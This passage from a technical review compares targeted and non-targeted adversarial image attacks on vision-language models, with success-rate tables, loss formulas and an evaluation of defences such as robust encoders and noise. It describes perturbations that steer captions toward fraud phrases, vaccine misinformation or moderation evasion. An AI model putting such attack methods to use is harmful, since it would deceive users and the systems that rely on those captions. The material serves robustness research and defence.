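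Zhang and colleagues obtained weak results on closed models in their basic set-up. Even at an average budget of 16/255, GDA's success rate reached only about 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They then gave each attack three CLIP surrogates and random changes to the input:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 45.7% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| VT-Attack | 64.3% | 58.5% | 63.7% |
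| GDA | 80.0% | 66.8% | 81.7% |

The general aids to transfer seem to have mattered more than the choice of attack. With them, even the 2023 feature-distance attack, which uses no text, did better than GDA without them. GDA's lead in this table again includes the benefit of concentrated limits. GPT-5.4 was no harder to fool than the older GPT-4o.

In a separate case study, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to sort 100 altered chest X-rays into four diagnostic categories, and it got 61% wrong. They give no error rate for the clean X-rays. In the one pair they print, the diagnosis changed from lung opacity to COVID-19, which they describe as hard to tell apart. Many of the 61 errors may have occurred without the attack.

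## How non-targeted and targeted attacks compare

Schlarmann and Hein ran both kinds of attack on OpenFlamingo with the same optimiser and budget, so their results are useful for comparing how much effort each takes. They attacked 100 COCO images at 1/255 and varied the number of APGD steps. The targeted column gives the share of outputs that contained the attacker's whole sentence.

| Steps | Non-targeted: CIDEr | Targeted: success rate |
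|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

The non-targeted attack removed about half of the CIDEr score in ten steps, assuming these images had a clean score close to the 84.01 measured in the larger test. The targeted attack had not succeeded on any image after ten steps and needed 500 steps to succeed on just over half of them.

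The two scores make the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. CIDEr falls gradually as captions get worse, whereas the targeted score counts only complete successes. After ten steps, the target sentence may have become far more probable without appearing in any output. The non-targeted attack was also far from complete at that point, since captions with an average CIDEr of 38.57 could still include many that are at least partly right.

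### Why a chosen sentence takes longer

An attack can more easily make the model output a wrong word that already has a reasonable probability than a word unrelated to the picture. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, "cat" 0.1 and "Please" 0.00001. To make "cat" the most probable word, the attack has to close a logit gap of log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8. For "Please", the gap is log(0.6/0.00001), or about 11. A targeted attack also has to make the chosen word the most probable one at every later position, while a non-targeted attack may need to change only one important word.

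Schlarmann and Hein tested two target sentences, using 500 steps: a short one, "Please reset your password", and a long one, "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination". As in their non-targeted tests, the prompt had either no example images or four, which the attacker could alter in some runs.

| Budget | Example images | Images altered | Short target | Long target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
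| 1/255 | none | the image to describe | 51.66% | 4.00% |
| 1/255 | four | the image to describe | 53.20% | 4.3% |
| 1/255 | four | all five | 86.00% | 23.20% |
| 4/255 | none | the image to describe | 100% | 83.80% |
| 4/255 | four | the image to describe | 100% | 89.3% |
| 4/255 | four | all five | 100% | 100% |

The long target has eight words and the short one has four. If every word had the same independent chance of success, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving about 27% for the long target at 1/255. The actual rate was 4%. One likely reason is that a single perturbation, limited to the same small size, has to produce twice as many words. The short target is also a stock phrase, so after "Please reset your", the model is likely to write "password" whatever the picture shows. With only two targets, we can't separate the effect of length from that of familiarity.

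Access to the example images helped targeted attacks much more than non-targeted ones. At 1/255, it raised success on the short target from 53.20% to 86.00%, but it made almost no difference to the non-targeted attack, which already ruined most captions by altering one image.

Targeted perturbations were also easier to damage at the small budget of 1/255. At 4/255, targeted attacks remained strong with only the largest 60% of the pixel changes, but at 1/255 they needed a larger share.

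When the attacker has full access to the model and a larger budget, targeted attacks are harder mainly because they take more computing time. Malik and colleagues report targeted success rates close to 100% on LLaVA with its standard encoder.

### What the attacker has to supply

A targeted attack has a practical advantage because it never needs a ground-truth caption. The attacker writes the target, so the loss can be computed without a description of the clean image. Scoring can also be simple. Schlarmann and Hein searched each output for the target sentence, which required no human captions or judge.

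The target can also be a picture. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a generator without labels on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images. The generator takes the features of one image and produces a perturbation to add to an unrelated image. It is trained to make a CLIP encoder's features for the perturbed image match those of the first image. Every picture in the collection can therefore serve as a target.

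The attacks in the earlier sections remove the need for ground-truth captions, a disadvantage that non-targeted attacks had and targeted attacks did not. A non-targeted attacker who uses the model's own output as the reference, or a feature loss, now needs even less than a targeted attacker, who must also choose a target.

### Success when the attack uses only the encoder

Zini and colleagues compared non-targeted and targeted attacks on four models by attacking only the vision encoder. Their targeted attack moves the image's features towards those of another image, whereas the non-targeted one moves them away from the clean image's features. They drew 1,000 pairs of images at random from ImageNet, so an attack might have to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. The table gives success rates in per cent at the smallest and largest budgets they used, 0.05 (about 13/255)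 and 0.20 (51/255).

| Model | Non-targeted, 0.05 | Non-targeted, 0.20 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 97.5 | 9.2 | 25.0 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 26.4 | 29.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 97.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The targeted criterion is much stricter than the non-targeted one. Suppose an attack made the model describe a third photograph unrelated to either image in the pair. The judge would almost always find the new description different from the clean one, so the non-targeted success rate would be close to 100%. It would rarely find that the description matched the target, so the targeted rate would be close to zero. We would expect most of the gap in the table from attacks that change the description without controlling it.

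Some random pairs will show similar things, such as two dogs, so Phi-3.5-Vision's 2% may be little more than chance. Zini and colleagues don't report how often the judge matched the clean descriptions to the random targets, which would have given a baseline.

Phi-3.5-Vision has been described as highly robust to targeted attacks, but it gave a changed description in at least 93% of the non-targeted tests. The low success rate of targeted attacks therefore mainly means that this attack couldn't steer the model toward a chosen output.

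Zini and colleagues also argue that non-targeted success levels off at small budgets while targeted success keeps growing. Only the Qwen2.5-VL results clearly support the claim about targeted success. Between the smallest and largest budgets, targeted success rose by less than five points on Granite-Vision and FastVLM and did not rise on Phi-3.5-Vision. A longer run might have raised the targeted rates, since the attack ran for only 50 steps and Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attack was still improving after 1,000. The loss may also be stricter than necessary, because it measures the distance to all the target image's features, while a matching one-sentence description requires only the main content.

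### When a targeted attack fails

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 200 COCO images as "A coconut." with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They classed only 38 images as susceptible, which required the loss on the target to fall below a threshold and the target word to appear in the model's freely generated output. For another nine images, the loss fell below the threshold but the word didn't appear.

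They then converted the model's intermediate values into rankings of possible next words. Where the image features enter the language model, the attack had moved "coconut" up the ranking by an average of 5,724 places for the susceptible images and 3,619 for a sample of the resistant ones. By the last layer, "coconut" was still 3,754 places higher than on clean images in the susceptible group, but 1,580 places lower in the resistant group. The language model seems to have reversed the shift for the resistant images.

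Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that counting exact matches with a target can make a model look robust when its image features are badly distorted. This is a good reason not to treat a low targeted success rate as evidence of safety. But in the failures they describe, the model still gave its original, correct description despite the distortion, so those attacks also failed by the non-targeted standard.

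Another of the paper's findings looks like a measurement error. After the word "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 images, whether clean or attacked. Different images should change the ranking at least a little, so the image may not have reached the model in that calculation. A word ranked 3,488th has a probability of at most 1/3,488 and therefore a loss of at least 8.2. That word alone would bring the average loss over the target's three tokens to at least 2.7, but the paper reports near-zero losses for the same target.

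### Counting the same images both ways

A fairer comparison applies both criteria to the same altered images. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this for several targeted transfer attacks in *SGHA-Attack*. They paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random COCO captions as targets and used GPT-4 to judge whether the attack had fooled the model and whether the output matched the target. M-Attack, an earlier method that randomly resizes and crops the image during the search, fooled the UniDiffuser model on 73.3% of the images and produced output that matched the target on 23.1%. On about half of the images, the output was therefore wrong but didn't match the target.

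The table gives both counts, as percentages, for two other models at 8/255. One version of AttackVLM compares the altered image with the target text, and the other compares it with a picture generated from that text. SGHA-Attack, the paper's own method, uses the five generated pictures that best fit the text and also matches features from the encoder's inner layers.

| Attack | LLaVA, 13B: fooled | LLaVA, 13B: target reached | LLaVA-NeXT, 72B: fooled | LLaVA-NeXT, 72B: target reached |
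|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 40.4 | 11.1 | 29.8 | 4.4 |
| AttackVLM, text | 67.7 | 27.6 | 33.7 | 4.1 |
| AttackVLM, picture | 88.0 | 61.0 | 49.9 | 15.6 |
| Chain-of-Attack | 88.9 | 42.4 | 60.3 | 10.6 |
| SGHA-Attack | 99.1 | 96.4 | 92.6 | 73.4 |

The gap between the counts is large for weak attacks and almost disappears for the strongest attack on LLaVA. Moving the features only part of the way to the target may be enough to prevent a correct description, while a stronger perturbation also makes the output reflect the target's meaning. But the highest rates may involve little transfer. Wang and colleagues adjust their settings to larger CLIP encoders of the type LLaVA uses, so the surrogate may have matched LLaVA's own encoder.

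This uncertainty about the encoder doesn't affect the tests on commercial models, but those tests used only 100 images and models that are no longer current. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of images on which the attack fooled the model, and the second is the percentage on which it reached the target.

| Attack and budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, 8/255 | 32 / 4 | 25 / 3 | 19 / 1 |
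| SGHA-Attack, 8/255 | 61 / 20 | 37 / 8 | 25 / 3 |
| M-Attack, 16/255 | 87 / 47 | 79 / 45 | 52 / 7 |
| SGHA-Attack, 16/255 | 97 / 79 | 89 / 67 | 67 / 26 |

At 8/255, SGHA-Attack reached the target on about a third of the images on which it fooled GPT-4o. At 16/255, where it also ran for three times as many steps, the share was about four fifths. Making the output wrong therefore transfers more easily than making it express a particular meaning. If the direction that leads towards "a cat by a window" in the surrogate is slightly off in the other model, the attack can fail to produce that meaning and still move the image away from its original content.

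These counts don't measure how well a dedicated non-targeted attack would have done, because every attack in the tables was targeted. Comparing rates across papers doesn't help much either. In *DarkLLM*, Sun and colleagues report a non-targeted success rate of 19.3% on COCO captions, while a separate table gives M-Attack targeted success rates of 34% to 66% on commercial models. The non-targeted perturbation has to work on any image, whereas M-Attack optimises a new one for each image, so the difference in rates doesn't show that targeted attacks are easier.

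### Does a target limit the attack or guide it?

Li and colleagues argue that choosing a target limits an attack's strength and tightly constrains its direction. Their example is a targeted attack on a picture of a bird eating an apple, which changes little in the caption except "apple" to "food". They are right in principle, because a non-targeted attacker can use any perturbation that a targeted attacker with the same budget can use. If both searches were perfect and we judged them only by how wrong the output was, having a target could never help.

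Real searches are imperfect, and their losses only approximate a change in meaning. Suppose a model writes "dog" whenever the first of two features is between −3 and 3, regardless of the second. The clean features are (0, 0), and the attack can move them a distance of 4. A loss that rewards only distance is equally high at (0, 4), where the caption is still "dog", and at (4, 0), where it isn't. With a target at (6, 0), the attack moves the features toward (4, 0), and the caption changes even though the attack doesn't reach the target. A badly chosen target, such as (0, 6), would lead the attack toward (0, 4) and leave the caption unchanged.

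MABA's lead over targeted attacks supports Li and colleagues' view only weakly, because no experiment in the paper changes only whether the attack has a target. Averaged over seven models, 55.30% of MABA's captions fell into the two worst GPTScore bands, compared with 36.87% for FOA, the best targeted attack. But MABA also used human captions, a penalty on singular values, a trained projector, and a method for varying the image borrowed from an older attack. The borrowed method doesn't explain all of MABA's strength, since Li and colleagues report that MABA does much better than the older attack.

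There is better evidence that a target can guide the search. When AttackVLM used a picture as its target instead of text, its targeted success on LLaVA rose from 27.6% to 61.0%, and the share of fooled outputs rose from 67.7% to 88.0%. PA-Attack is non-targeted, but it pulls the features towards an average of other images, and it did more damage than a plain feature attack with the same number of steps. It was weaker when guided by the image most similar to the clean one, which fits the example above, since a target that close gives the search a poor direction.

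However, an attack that reaches its target more often doesn't always fool the model more often. Chain-of-Attack fooled LLaVA-NeXT more often than the picture version of AttackVLM (60.3% against 49.9%) but reached the target less often (10.6% against 15.6%). Lapid and Sipper's encoder attacks allow a more direct comparison of the two goals. The targeted and non-targeted versions lowered CLIP similarity by roughly similar amounts, but small differences are unreliable because the baselines shifted.

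An evaluator can run a non-targeted attack and several targeted ones on each image and keep whichever result is most wrong. M-Attack fooled LLaVA on 40.4% of images with one target each. If success with different targets were independent, trying three would raise this to 79%. The real gain would be smaller because the attack fails on some images whatever the target, but extra runs can't weaken the combined attack. The Robust CLIP pipeline already does this for visual question answering, where it adds runs that target the answer "Maybe" to its non-targeted attack.

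### What each attack is good for

An attacker who wants the model to output a specific message needs a targeted attack. Schlarmann and Hein describe how such attacks could direct people to a malicious website or spread false information. "Please reset your password" could be the first step of a fraud, and the vaccination sentence could pass for a news caption. Schlarmann and Hein also warn about systems that write news articles from pictures, where one false description could reach many readers.

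Attackers may also choose the output to manipulate automatic content moderation. Zhang, Ye and colleagues describe a model labeling a harmless landscape as violent or explicit, which could lead a platform to remove it. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) reports success rates of 94–96% at producing arbitrary captions, including offensive ones, by changing seven of an image's 577 patches. The attack can also produce slang terms intended to get past moderation filters. Because it limits how many patches may change, its success rates aren't comparable with those of attacks that make small changes across the whole image.

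Moderation can also fail by letting a forbidden picture through. To cause this, an attacker needs only a caption that leaves out the forbidden content, not a particular false caption. A non-targeted attack may be enough, although the new caption could happen to describe something else that the filter blocks.

The simplest use of a non-targeted attack is disruption, because an attacker who only wants a system to fail has no reason to spend effort choosing the error. Li and colleagues mention detection systems in the physical world and software agents that operate websites as possible targets. They also cite a study in which adversarial images reduced the route completion rate of vehicles that rely on vision-language models by 61.11%.

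The same methods could protect people who don't want software to describe their photographs. A non-targeted attack suits this purpose because the owner of a picture doesn't care which wrong caption a model produces. Using the model's own output as the reference, or using a feature loss, would let the owner protect a whole album without writing captions. Protection is difficult, though, because the owner doesn't know which model will process the picture and won't find out if the attack fails. A model may also still recognize the sensitive detail, much as LLaVA could still name the brand of a monitor in an attacked photograph.

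Testing robustness mainly requires non-targeted attacks, because a model that resists an attack meant to produce one chosen sentence may fail in many other ways. Targeted attacks are still useful for testing whether an attacker could control what users read. A hospital might worry about any wrong description of a scan, while a company running a customer-service assistant might worry more about the assistant giving users links to fraudulent websites.

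### Which attack a user would notice

A user could notice an attack from either the altered pixels or the strange output. At the same budget, the pixel changes are probably about as visible in targeted attacks as in non-targeted ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 8/255, the targeted attacks that stayed within the budget produced images with a structural similarity of 0.83–0.90 to the clean ones. The non-targeted VT-Attack scored 0.898 in a separate study at the same budget. But a targeted attacker may need a larger budget to succeed, especially on a closed model, which makes the changes easier to see. SGHA-Attack's structural similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the budget was raised to 16/255.

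In a non-targeted attack, the attacker has no control over how plausible the error is, and the outputs are often absurd to anyone who can see the picture. At 1/255, OpenFlamingo described a banana drink as "A pug in an onion" and a plate of Japanese food as Serena Williams and her husband at an inauguration. At 4/255, it described the banana drink as "Armadillo is riding armadillo".

A targeted attacker can choose a message that suits the picture, such as a false health story for a photograph of a hospital patient. The attacker can even change one detail of the caption and leave the rest alone. To do this, *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* adds a loss that keeps the parts of the adapter's output unrelated to the target close to their clean values. A caption with one false detail among several true ones should be much harder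 to spot than a caption describing a pug in an onion.

Targeted outputs can also look suspicious, such as a request to reset a password in response to a holiday photograph. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 described the target, a cat near a window, but called the image a "stylized or glitchy digital rendering" with a distorted, almost 3D effect. This description would give a user reason to doubt the picture.

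Schlarmann and Hein state that users wouldn't notice the perturbations and might trust the false text because the model is usually reliable. Neither they nor Zini and colleagues tested whether people notice false captions, so the advantage of targeted attacks here is plausible but unmeasured. This advantage also depends on the user. A blind person who relies on a model to describe photographs can't compare the caption with the picture, and may find "A girl surfing in the sand" more believable than an unexpected request to reset a password.

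## What defences do against each kind of attack

A defence can stop targeted attacks and still leave a model open to non-targeted ones. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's vision encoder with one trained to resist perturbations. Their attacks could no longer make the model write a chosen sentence, but they could still cut its caption score by more than half.

### Turning the encoder attack into a training method

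Their method, FARE, fine-tunes a copy f of CLIP's encoder. The aim is to keep its features for an attacked image close to the features that the original encoder f₀ gives the clean image:

$$\min_{f}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\|f(x_i+\delta)-f_0(x_i)\|_2^2$$

The inner maximisation is an encoder-only attack with a feature-distance loss. For each training image, ten PGD steps push the features away from those of the clean image, and training then adjusts the encoder's weights to bring them back. Like the attack, the method needs no captions or labels. Schlarmann and colleagues used only the images from ImageNet, and two passes through them took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The new encoder imitates the original on clean images, so it can replace the original in LLaVA while the rest of the model stays unchanged.

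The FARE loss uses only the class token, although LLaVA takes the patch tokens as input. Including all the tokens in the loss took more memory and brought no improvement. But *VEAttack* found that the patch tokens worked better for attacks on LLaVA. This difference may be because training changes weights that both kinds of token share, whereas an attack can only change the pixels.

An older method, TeCoA, does need labels, because it trains the encoder to match each attacked image with the right ImageNet class name. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this can distort the features of anything outside those classes. TeCoA also controls only the direction of the feature vector, although LLaVA's output depends on its length too. At a training budget of 4/255, TeCoA moved the features of clean images by an average squared distance of 292.7, compared with 47.6 for FARE. Under a feature attack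 at 4/255, the distance from the original clean features was 903.8 for the undefended encoder, 335.0 for TeCoA and 81.9 for FARE.

### Both kinds of attack on the same encoder

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder. The non-targeted attack is the pipeline with several human texts. COCO figures are CIDEr scores, VQAv2 figures are accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives the share of targeted attacks at 4/255 that produced the whole target text.

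| Encoder and training budget | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 | 3.3% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 2.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 0% |

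With the stronger FARE encoder, no targeted attack succeeded, but the non-targeted attack at 4/255 cut the COCO score by 60% and VQAv2 accuracy by 55%.

The targeted test was demanding, with six target texts on 25 images each and 10,000 steps of APGD. Against the undefended encoder at 2/255, APGD succeeded in only 59.3% of cases with 500 steps, but in all cases with 10,000. Zero successes in 150 attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

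Some of the failed targeted attacks still changed the caption's meaning. For an unaltered photograph of a skier, LLaVA with the stronger FARE encoder wrote "A person wearing a red jacket is skiing down a snowy hill". After an attack meant to make it output a warning to sell stocks, it wrote "A man is standing in front of a computer screen". This is a non-targeted success, but the count of successful targeted attacks leaves it out. The computer screen may come from the target text, since LLaVA with the TeCoA encoder wrote almost the same false caption.

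Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that their encoder makes stealthy attacks by third parties impossible. Their results support this only for attackers who need the model to output an exact text and who keep the perturbation within 4/255. An attacker who only needs a false description still has a good chance of success.

The logit gaps in the earlier example, about 1.8 for "cat" and 11 for "Please", help explain this. If a defence keeps the attack from changing any gap by more than 3, the attack can still replace "dog" with "cat" but can't make the model write "Please".

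An attacker without human captions may do less damage than the table suggests. Extra reference texts matter most against robust encoders, and this attacker has only one, the model's own output, unless they sample more.

Robust encoders do much better against images made for a different encoder. Images attacked using OpenFlamingo at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's COCO score to 25.5 with the standard encoder, but LLaVA scored 108.8 with the stronger FARE encoder, no worse than on clean images. An attacker who relies on transfer would therefore need a surrogate closer to the robust encoder.

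### When the budget doubles

Malik and colleagues tested targeted attacks at 8/255, twice FARE's training budget. They retrained the FARE encoder for larger images and ran 10,000 APGD steps on 25 COCO photographs with three target texts each. The attacks largely succeeded. The non-targeted attack had already removed most of FARE's COCO score at 8/255. In one example, the caption of a woman playing tennis became "A person dressed as a fox is standing on a baseball field".

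Malik and colleagues describe FARE as only partly resistant to targeted attacks at 4/255, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues found no successful ones. The choice of target texts may explain part of the difference. Malik's three texts include "Please Reset Your Password", a short stock phrase of the kind that was easiest to produce in the 2023 experiments. The larger image size could also matter.

### Encoders trained on attacked images and captions

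FARE has to stay close to CLIP's original features, and Malik and colleagues think this limits how robust it can become. In June 2026 they instead built LLaVA around encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on large sets of captioned web images. They then trained the adapter and language model to work with each encoder.

To choose among the candidate encoders, they fitted a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's, then tested how well the mapped features classified attacked images using only the class names. This test takes much less compute than training a full vision-language model. The encoders pretrained on captions did best.

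The next table gives average scores for LLaVA on two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and four question-answering datasets (accuracy in per cent). The attack is the pipeline with several texts at 8/255.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 0 |
| FARE | ImageNet images, no labels | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54 | 14.19 |
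| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 54.33 | 7.26 | 36.60 | 10.12 |
| AdvXL-G | web images with captions, then ImageNet | 85.71 | 34.39 | 45.81 | 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web images with captions | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86 | 25.92 |

AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by about 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy. It has the same architecture as LLaVA's CLIP encoder, so its size doesn't explain the gain. Retraining LLaVA doesn't explain it either. In a separate experiment, Malik's group also fine-tuned the whole language model around FARE's encoder, and the COCO score under the same attack was still only 18.03, compared with 47.12 for AdvXL-G. The paper reports that both versions it built on AdvXLCLIP-L also suppressed targeted attacks at 8/255.

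*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) had already reported significant benefits from large-scale adversarial pretraining on images and text. Malik and colleagues go further and argue that captions matter more than scale alone. The evidence for this claim is weaker because the encoder trained only on ImageNet also saw far less data. A fair test would need an equally large encoder trained adversarially without captions.

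Even the best of these encoders leaves a model vulnerable. The non-targeted attack cut AdvXLCLIP-L's average caption score by 57% and its accuracy by half. Adding a robust encoder beside a standard one doesn't help much. When LLaVA used both AdvXL-G and CLIP, a single-text attack at 4/255 lowered its COCO score to 18.07, compared with 93.21 for AdvXL-G alone, because the attacker could still exploit CLIP.

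### Adversarial training of the whole model

The standard attack on a ground-truth text can also serve as a training loss, where θ stands for the weights that the training may change:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\right]$$

Malik and colleagues perturbed each training image with three PGD steps at 4/255 and updated the adapter and language model while keeping the encoder fixed. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the average caption score under the strong attack at 8/255 rose from 41.6 to 43.5, and accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%.

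With the standard CLIP encoder, the same training failed. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and both were still about zero under the strong attack. The training may have failed because the attacked features no longer contain information about what is in the picture, such as a dog. The language model can't recover that missing information, and training it to write "dog" anyway may teach it to rely less on the picture.

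The paper reports this failure only with CLIP's encoder frozen, so a method that repairs the encoder at the same time might still work. But updating the encoder didn't help when it was already robust. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

### Random noise at test time

Adding random noise to each image before giving it to the model is a defence that takes much less compute. Malik and colleagues tried Gaussian and uniform noise on LLaVA with its standard encoder. The noise raised scores under the strong non-targeted attack from near zero to levels comparable with those of robust models, and changed scores on clean images little.

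Adding noise changes pixel values, which can stop a perturbation tuned to those exact values from working while leaving the objects in the photograph recognisable. The feature measurements fit this explanation. As the noise increased, the average cosine similarity between attacked and clean features rose from 0.53 to 0.71 for CLIP. For the adversarially trained model, it was already about 0.95 and barely changed, since the attack had altered the features little in the first place.

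The defence is most useful when the attacker doesn't know about it. An attacker who does can search for a perturbation that works on average over the noise η:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[-\log p(y \mid x+\delta+\eta)\right]$$

At each step, the attacker adds several random samples of noise to the image and averages the gradients. Malik and colleagues ran this attack with a noise range that covered the one used in the defence, and the defence still improved the scores substantially. However, they state that this benefit doesn't extend to attackers who adapt fully to the defence, and they present noise as a practical measure against attackers with limited knowledge.

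This makes noise a reasonable precaution against altered images that are already circulating, but poor evidence that a model is secure. If a popular system added noise by default, attackers would soon know. The averaged attack also gets stronger with more noise samples and more steps, so a model that withstands one version may not withstand a stronger one. Attackers who randomly resize or crop images to improve transfer may also unintentionally produce perturbations that resist noise.

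Changing the prompt was much less effective. Malik's group warned the model that the image might be adversarial, or put random text before the request. Earlier work had found that such changes helped against a single-text attack, but under the stronger pipeline they improved the undefended model only marginally.

### What robustness costs on clean images

The table shows how LLaVA performed with each of three encoders in tests by Malik and colleagues. POPE measures how well the model avoids inventing objects, using questions about whether a named object is in the picture. The last three rows show the percentage drop in the COCO score when an ordinary image defect goes from its mildest to its most severe level.

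| Test | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, CIDEr | 121.30 | 108.69 | 120.31 |
| VQAv2, accuracy | 75.46% | 67.10% | 72.38% |
| TextVQA, accuracy | 42.86% | 31.00% | 38.98% |
| POPE, F1 score | 86.35 | 77.06 | 83.42 |
| Loss from fog | 14.47% | 84.34% | 60.80% |
| Loss from low contrast | 31.20% | 93.99% | 94.88% |
| Loss from JPEG compression | 10.66% | 7.73% | 2.98% |

FARE lowers clean scores by about a tenth on COCO and VQAv2 but by more than a quarter on TextVQA. Reading text in an image depends on small details, and an encoder trained to ignore small pixel changes may lose some of them. AdvXLCLIP-L reduces scores much less on all three datasets. Adversarial training of the rest of the model further lowers the average clean caption score from 96.1 to 92.1 and accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%.

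As fog thickens or contrast fades, performance drops far more for both robust encoders in the table than for the undefended one, a weakness that the usual clean scores don't show. This may be because fog and low contrast make the differences between neighbouring areas of an image as small as the changes the encoders were trained to ignore. Malik and colleagues emphasise that their encoders handle image defects better than earlier robust ones, which is true for most defects.

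A defender can limit the loss of performance on unaltered images by training against smaller perturbations. The 2/255 version of FARE scored about seven points higher than the 4/255 version on clean COCO images, but about ten points lower under attack at 4/255. The right choice depends on how often users are likely to encounter altered images, because the defence also affects every ordinary one. With the stronger FARE encoder, for example, LLaVA described an unaltered photograph of a hospital bed and monitor as "A computer monitor is sitting on a table".
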